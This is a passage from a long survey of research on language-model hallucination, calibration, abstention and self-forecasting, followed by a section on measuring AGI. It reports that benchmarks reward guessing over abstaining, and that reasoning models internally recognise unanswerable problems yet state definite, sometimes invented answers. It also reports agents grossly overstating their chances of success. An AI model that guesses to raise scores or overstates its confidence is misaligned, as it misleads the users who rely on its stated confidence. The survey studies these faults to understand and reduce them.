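Scores rose quickly over the following year. The table gives approximate numbers per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates. Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its results are not directly comparable with those of version 1.

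| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 36 | 54 |

The Claude models improved mainly by knowing more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5.1's hallucination rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best model of November 2025, had a rate of about 49%. Fable 5.1 lacked the answer much less often than Claude 4.1 Opus, but when it did, it was more likely to give a wrong one. The rates aren't directly comparable, because each covers only the questions that the model lacked the answer to. Mistaken answers may look especially plausible on the questions Fable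 5.1 still gets wrong.

OpenAI's models changed in the other direction. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

By the beginning of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the new version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It got fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, but its index was not among the top three, so it can't have got much more than 48% of the questions right. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

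Contamination from the published questions does not seem to have distorted the scores. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

A low hallucination rate means little on its own. Artificial Analysis reports that the lowest rate on version 1 in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B. That model has only about a billion weights and is unlikely to know many of the answers. Rates can also differ widely between tests. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and that OpenAI changed the figure to 2% later that day. Both figures are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured on questions chosen to be hard.

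Gemini 4 Carbon's results also show that it did not abstain at random. It was right on more than 90% of the questions it attempted. If it had skipped questions at random, it presumably could have answered about 90% of the skipped ones correctly too, and no model has come near 90% on the whole test. Something in the model must distinguish, at least roughly, the questions it can answer from those it can't.

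### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Researchers found signs of such self-knowledge before ChatGPT was released. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. They had a model answer a question, such as who the first president of the United States was. They then gave it a new prompt with the question, its proposed answer, and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They measured its confidence by the probability it gave to option A, which they called P(True), rather than asking it to describe its confidence in words.

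The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Without examples, the estimates were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%, but they became reasonably well calibrated after the model saw 20 worked examples. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. Disagreement among the attempts, such as naming four different presidents, suggests that any one of them may be wrong.

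Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging options written by people, partly because they tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Models in Epoch AI's tests similarly preferred their own work.

On multiple-choice questions, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well, but both accuracy and calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", because even the largest model was biased against choosing it. Choosing "none of the above" differs from abstaining, but both require a model to reject every specific answer offered.

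Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. For each question, the researchers collected 30 attempts. If 20 were right, they trained the model to predict a two-thirds chance of knowing the answer. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for the largest model, after training on trivia alone and after training on four kinds of task.

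| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but only weakly to stories and school maths. On new subjects, its calibration was often poor even where it ranked questions well.

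A model could predict its own success without self-knowledge, by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so its predictions depended at least partly on something specific to itself.

Most of these models had only been pre-trained. The team also tried a version that had been trained further to be helpful and harmless, and its probabilities looked badly calibrated. Making them all less extreme by a fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests, so the extra training had exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the underlying information.

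### Reading uncertainty from activations

The probability a model assigns to its own words is an unreliable guide to whether they are true. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) explains that a model can assign high probability to a false statement because training rewards likely continuations of text. The probability also depends on wording, so a model that is certain who the first US president was may still divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". Many researchers therefore look for uncertainty in a model's activations instead.

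Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested whether a model's activations reveal that a person or company was missing from its training data. They used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights whose training data is public. They started with facts, such as the birthplace of the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, and replaced the names with similar-sounding invented ones. Searches of samples confirmed that the real names typically appeared in the training data at least a hundred times and the invented names at most a couple of times.

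The team then trained a probe on the activations at the last token of each name. The probe distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than two billion weights. A second probe used the activations just before the model completed the sentence to predict whether it was about to give a specific answer, such as "Victoria", or a general one, such as "a region in Australia".

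The philosopher Paul Grice described the unwritten rules of cooperative conversation. Under these rules, a speaker who doesn't know where a cyclist was born should say something vaguer that is still true. The Pythia models overwhelmingly gave specific answers instead, even about people who did not exist. When given both a false specific answer and a true general one, the larger models also assigned a higher probability to the false one. More background about the person strengthened this preference.

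So these models carried a signal that a name was unfamiliar, but it did not affect what they wrote. Pythia models have had only pre-training, though, and in ordinary text a place name usually comes after "was born in", whether or not the reader has heard of the person. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the signal would have no effect on a model trained to abstain. The probe also detected unfamiliar names rather than missing facts, and a name may appear a thousand times in training data that never states where the person was born.

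Errors about familiar things are much harder to detect. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests the small model Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists. On many of them, the model could supply the relevant facts separately but still got the combined question wrong, and a signal that a name is unfamiliar is little help in catching such errors. Over all the questions, detectors that read the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.66, and those that measured uncertainty in its output had 0.53 to 0.58. Even on the questions where the model could supply both facts, the best detector reached only 0.73.

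A model's wording may not reflect any internal signal it has of its own uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' expressed uncertainty agreed only moderately with their internal uncertainty. It adds that this mismatch can mislead users, because they rely on the confidence a model expresses.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A model may not know an answer because the question is unclear or because it lacks the relevant fact. If someone asks for the population of Springfield, the model should ask which of the many towns with that name they mean. It should look up the figure if someone asks for the population of a particular village and it doesn't have it. *Wrong with Confidence* counts asking for missing information as a proper way to abstain.

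*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could tell questions that are uncertain from questions that are beyond their abilities. Some of the more than 3,500 questions had no single answer or left out necessary information, such as a number in a maths problem. The rest had definite answers but were hard to solve without tools. Each model could answer, reply that the question was uncertain, or reply that the answer was beyond its abilities.

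For each kind of uncertainty, the researchers calculated an F1 score from 0 to 100. The score combines the share of cases a model identified with the share of its labels that were correct. The table gives results on the knowledge questions.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recognising a faulty question | Recognising its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3% | 74.2 | 67.4 |
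| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3% | 72.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 5.4% | 69.8 | 4.0 |

All four models were fairly good at identifying faulty questions, but they differed greatly in how well they identified questions beyond their knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash answered by far the most questions correctly, yet it was among the worst at identifying those it lacked the knowledge to answer.

To score how well models recognise their limits, the researchers counted an answerable question as beyond a model whenever it failed to answer correctly, including when it abstained. A model that abstained on every answerable question could therefore get a perfect score, even if it knew the answers. Caution may explain part of the lead held by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

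Written reasoning often made this kind of self-knowledge worse. On maths problems, the version of Qwen3-235B trained to reason was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (80.0% compared with 78.9%), but it scored zero for recognising its own limits, while the ordinary version scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems leads models to treat every problem as solvable and to attribute their failures to the question. This can't be true of all reasoning models, since GPT-5 mini had the highest score of any model on the same measure, 89.5. Reasoning also raised Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge questions from 4.0 to 35.6.

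### Predicting which tasks will succeed

People who delegate work to a model want to know in advance whether it can do the job. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. The prompt warned that a wrong forecast of success would have serious consequences. All the models were overconfident, although most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

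The researchers then tested whether models' forecasts improve after failures. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result. All of this stayed in its context, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. They ran 512 such sequences for each model.

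Each model could solve half the contracts, so accepting every contract would break even on average. A model that recognised which contracts it could solve and accepted only those would earn $0.50 per contract offered. If a model declined half the contracts and succeeded on 60% of the rest, it would earn 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = $0.10 per contract offered.

Experience improved some models' decisions more than their forecasts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only somewhat less overconfident, and it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. But by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It could already rank tasks to some degree by how likely it was to solve them, and this ability became profitable once it declined the ones it ranked lowest. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero.

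Every model remained somewhat overconfident, even when shown a record of its failures. The contracts should also have been easier to judge than ordinary work, because the researchers chose only tasks that either all or none of the original models could solve.

The models' decisions were otherwise sensible. They consistently accepted contracts when they put the chance of success above a certain level and declined those below it, so their losses came mainly from overly optimistic forecasts.

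In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and updated their forecasts after every action. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives a precise definition of what such a forecast should estimate:

confidence at step t ≈ P(the whole task succeeds | everything seen up to step t)

A model's chance of completing a long task is different from the chance that its latest step was correct. Small risks of error add up over many steps, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that judged its chance of success by its last step would be far too confident.

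Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked on a task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with it. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, which at first improved their rankings of tasks by likelihood of success. Later their confidence also slowly rose on tasks they would fail, and the rankings got worse. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

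In the two experiments with short tasks, the researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before making its forecast. They had no human results for comparison, but they cite an earlier study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models were about as good as people, or better, at ranking items by how likely they were to get them right. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

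Some newer models were still overconfident in October 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' forecasts of their own success on two sets of tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On the easier set, GLM-5.2's Brier score was 0.21, while the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

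Reviewing finished work doesn't reliably help either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Agents' forecasts before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Their estimates were best calibrated when the researchers told them to look for bugs in the work.

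## Why do models guess, and what makes them abstain?

Models often give an answer even when they carry some signal that it is likely to be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an influential explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pre-training makes some errors statistically unavoidable, and that models score higher on most tests by guessing than by abstaining, because "I don't know" gets no credit.

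Their first example is Kalai's own birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the date and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Why pre-training produces errors

The first part of the argument compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose someone mixes valid statements from the training data with an equal number of random false ones, and a classifier has to sort them. Any language model can do this job. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

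share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share misclassified − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, concerns the statements that the classifier accepts. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their total share of the training data. If V/E and δ are small, a model can't write accurately about a subject unless it can also tell true statements from false ones.

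A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The classifier rejects every date because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364. It is wrong only about the true statements, which make up half the mixture, so it misclassifies 50%. Because no statement passes the threshold, δ is zero and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model gets the birthday wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

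The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors. Real data does, which would probably lead the model to make more errors. The bound is useful only when δ is small. Pre-training tends to make it small, because otherwise the model could fit the training data better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A small δ is a kind of calibration, but it concerns how often a model writes something, not how confident it says it is. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large, because the training data is full of people stating dates.

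The theory also predicts which facts will cause trouble. Country capitals appear in the training data again and again, while an ordinary person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing, that the share of one-off observations in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, about one in five further sightings should be of a new species. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with at least 99% probability

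error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose the data has 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. Then s is 20%, the second term is 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5. A model with a δ of zero must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements the third term grows to 11.8 points, and the guaranteed error rate drops below 8%. The theorem also assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the training data mentions it.

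An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had no notion of truth separate from the training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The newer version separates valid statements from false ones and counts "I don't know" as valid.

Models hallucinate about more than one-off facts. They have often invented references to books and articles, although most titles appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They also attribute miscounted letters to the model. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it receives text as tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and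 counted one.

The bound applies to any model with a small δ, and later training can change δ. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

### When guessing pays

The second part of the argument is that hallucinations persist after later training because most tests reward guessing. On these tests a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so even a wild guess is better for its score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking guide may still rate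 "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let t be the confidence a model should have before it answers, and let each error cost t/(1 − t) points. Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience index, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

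Penalizing errors is an old idea, and several national exams have done it. Kalai and colleagues also propose that the question state the penalty and that the tests companies already compete on include it. A separate hallucination test has little effect if every other test rewards guessing.

A revised version of the paper, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how accuracy can mislead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

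| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Its extra guesses added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones, so only about 9% of those guesses were right, compared with 43% of its answers when it chose which questions to answer. It had therefore been abstaining mostly on questions it could not answer.

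### What later training does to abstention

In 2023, OpenAI published an early example of how later training affects calibration. The pre-trained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the version that had gone through reinforcement learning was noticeably less so. Kadavath and colleagues had already largely corrected a similar loss of calibration in an Anthropic model.

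*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention directly, with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made some of the maths and science questions by taking ordinary problems and deleting the information before the final question.

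To isolate the effect of reasoning training, researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average when they should have, and were worse at abstaining even in maths and science. When one of them, s1.1, could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern as its reasoning effort changed.

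The models often noticed the problem. Their written reasoning expressed more uncertainty than their final answers, which were definite and sometimes relied on details the models had made up. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models recognize internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage taught it to imitate example replies, and the second used preferences between pairs of replies. These two stages improved abstention on most kinds of question. The third stage rewarded answers that a program had checked and found correct, much like the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and abstention got worse. This is direct evidence that rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, though it comes from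 one family of models.

The results depend on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify replies as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human ones 88% of the time. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer reasoning models don't all guess. GPT-5-mini, for instance, abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and in Ren and colleagues' tests it was the best of 18 models at recognising its limits in maths. Evidently, reasoning training doesn't always make a model worse at abstaining.

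### Checking an answer twice

Making a model abstain more usually removes some right answers along with the wrong ones. In the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues measured this with a double-check, in which a model answers the same question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the software returns the first answer; otherwise, the model abstains. The table gives results per 100 SimpleQA questions, with no scoring rule in the prompt. The error counts are calculated from the paper's published scores.

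| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Errors avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33% | 8% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 errors and 7 right answers, so it is worth using if the harm from an error is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a right answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, the harm must be more than about half the benefit. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a company that cared only about accuracy would reject the check.

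When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because Kalai and colleagues used a different check there, in which the model chooses the better of its two answers and never abstains.

Double-checking also can't catch a mistake that a model makes both times. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, looks for a better warning sign in how models reach agreement over several rounds of discussion.

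### Announcing the scoring rule

Stating the scoring rule helps even without a second answer. When errors were penalized by one point, telling the models so raised GPT-5's average score on SimpleQA from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

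In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted the model to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. They also told it that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 70% confident. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers then made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

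The table compares the I-CALM prompt with two alternatives on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. One alternative simply tells the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The other keeps only the answers in which the model states the most confidence, with the cut-off set so that the number of answers matches I-CALM's. Each cell gives the share of errors avoided, followed by the share of right answers lost.

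| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 88% / 53% | 47% / 16% | 100% / 99% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 66% / 18% | 48% / 15% | 64% / 36% |
| I-CALM | 64% / 19% | 50% / 12% | 69% / 20% |

The plain instruction has unpredictable effects. It made Llama refuse almost everything and more than halved the number of right answers from GPT-5 mini. I-CALM gave Llama a much better trade-off than the cut-off did, but the cut-off was slightly better for GPT-5 mini and is simpler.

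The models didn't treat the announced points as a rational test-taker would. In a version of the prompt without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100. GPT-5 mini should then have answered only when it was more than 99.4% sure, but the share of errors it avoided barely changed, from 48% to 47%. They also raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, far more than a right answer could earn, so the model should have stopped answering altogether. It became more cautious, avoiding 78% of its errors, but still gave 68% of the right answers it could have given.

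### Rewarding honest confidence in training

Developers could instead build the penalty into training. One method has the model state a confidence c with each answer and deducts the answer's Brier score from the reward. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c equals p. A model that learns from this penalty has a reason to report its confidence honestly, which a reward for right answers alone doesn't give it. The user or the software can then choose a threshold to suit the task.

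On SimpleQA, without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini made 73% fewer errors than o4-mini but also gave 22% fewer right answers. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of any particular reward.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A hospital might want assurance that no more than 10% of the answers it receives will be wrong. Statistical methods can provide this for almost any model, given a set of test questions with known answers. Suppose 1,000 of a model's answers pass a confidence cut-off and 80 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 8%, and the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is just under 10%, so the cut-off is acceptable. Anyone who tries several cut-offs has to allow for the chance that one passes by luck. Zong and colleagues develop a rule of this kind for confidence stated in words.

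The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the test questions, and it doesn't limit how many right answers the model withholds. If a model's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, the software may have to discard nearly every answer to reach 10%. In the cut-off results on PopQA, which carried no guarantee, GPT-5 mini lost 18% of its right answers when avoiding about two-thirds of its errors, while Llama lost 36%.

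### Looking facts up

Unlike abstaining, which only removes an error, search can replace it with the right answer. It is the natural remedy for one-off facts, since a model that learned little from an obituary may still find it easily online. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but don't say by how much. They also point out that a model still has to decide what to do when the search finds nothing. If a test gives no credit for abstaining, guessing remains the better strategy. Search can't find some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, and it doesn't help with counting errors.

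### When the stakes are medical

How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm its errors do. Suppose a doctor gets no benefit from an abstention, and a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. With the SimpleQA figures, Gemini 3 Pro would score 71 − 3 × 28 = −13 per 100 questions without the double-check and 61 − 3 × 9 = 34 with it. If an error did nine times as much harm, the scores would be −181 and −20, and the doctor would be better off using neither version. These figures come from trivia questions, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how well Gemini answers medical questions.

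In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that even very accurate models often answered multiple-choice medical questions when they were uncertain. Giving them an explicit option to abstain consistently helped them do so, far more than altering the questions did. Larger models and more advanced prompts brought little improvement. An exam's format, and not only its scoring, can therefore lead a model to guess.

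*Knowing When to Abstain* measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which produces a set of answer options that should include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The model can answer if the set contains only option B, but should abstain or pass the question to a doctor if it contains A, B and D. The paper reports that the method generally identified overconfident answers reliably, though calibration in some proprietary models needs further study.

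### What the incentive account leaves unexplained

Developers don't have to train their models to maximise public test scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it got fewer SimpleQA questions right than o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon abstains far more than many of its rivals. Three of the four researchers who proposed the theory worked at OpenAI at the time, and their emphasis on public benchmarks draws attention away from the rewards that companies choose. Kalai and colleagues can reply that leaderboards put pressure on developers without determining what they do. Their experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour more cautious systems, but it doesn't show how much the present rules have influenced any company's decisions.

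Incentives also can't fix a wrong estimate of p. The rule to answer when p exceeds t works only if the model's estimate is good. A harsher penalty would make the overconfident models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments accept fewer contracts, but the models would still misjudge which ones they could complete.

Some of the damage to Tülu 3's ability to abstain happened before its answers were scored. It became much worse at handling questions with missing details during the first stage of post-training, when it only imitated example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples included too few incomplete questions. If so, developers should add examples in which the reply asks for the missing detail, because a model that has rarely seen such replies may not produce one, however heavily wrong answers are penalized.

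The choice between answering and abstaining is also too simple for many conversations. Someone who asks when Kalai was born might find "sometime in autumn" useful, but a test that marks responses only as right, wrong or abstaining has no proper score for it. People also rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without such an instruction are closer to ordinary use, where the model has to estimate how much harm a mistake would do.

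## How close to general intelligence do these results put current systems?

By late 2026, leading models could learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person and had helped settle famous mathematical problems. They still gained less from experience on a job than they could have, and often misjudged what they knew. Whether such a system has general intelligence depends on how one weighs its strengths and gaps. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that AGI has no agreed definition, and that many proposed definitions come from AI companies and tend to reflect what their own models do best.

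### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from a century of data on which mental abilities tend to go together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points.

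| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model scored any points on the storage tests, which must take place in a new session with external tools turned off. A user might give a model a phone number, a short story or a rule about email sign-offs, then check whether it can use this information after 48 hours or a week of other experience.

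The low scores for working memory come mostly from tasks with sound and images. GPT-5 got both points for text but only two of the other eight. A typical text task is to add a number to a short list and then reverse the list. Everything a model needs for the text tasks is in its context, so the scheme doesn't test whether a model can keep a secret word in Hangman or follow thousands of changes in a long text.

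Four of the ten points for retrieving memories require a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA without search, and both models got none of them. Cutting the rate from 44% to 6% would earn no points. A model that refused every question would meet the limit, although Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat such limits as necessary rather than sufficient. The scheme has no separate points for stating an honest level of confidence.

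The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) relied on the published scores. The advances of 2026 might change the total less than expected. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing to the total. In reasoning, it lacked only three points, two for finding the rule behind a pattern and one for adapting when a rule changes without warning, so better performance on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI could add at most three points there.

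### Averages and weakest parts

Adding up domain scores lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its average is 81, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of all ten scores) and its minimum are both 0. The table shows how these measures change as the weakest domain improves while the others stay at 90.

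| Weakest domain | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81.1 | 57 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | 86 | 85 | 83 | 50 |

A total lack of memory barely lowers the average. The geometric mean is too sensitive to the lowest score, rising from 0 to 57 when the weakest domain gains a single point.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and zero for storing memories would earn nine points for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system that totalled 90% without long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

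Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a single score that penalises uneven abilities. It uses a family of means,

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58% (Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57%).

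These figures depend partly on how Fourati handles zero scores. GPT-5 scored zero for storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. A number a thousand times smaller would have halved the result to 8%. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice, and would be about 22% with a true zero.

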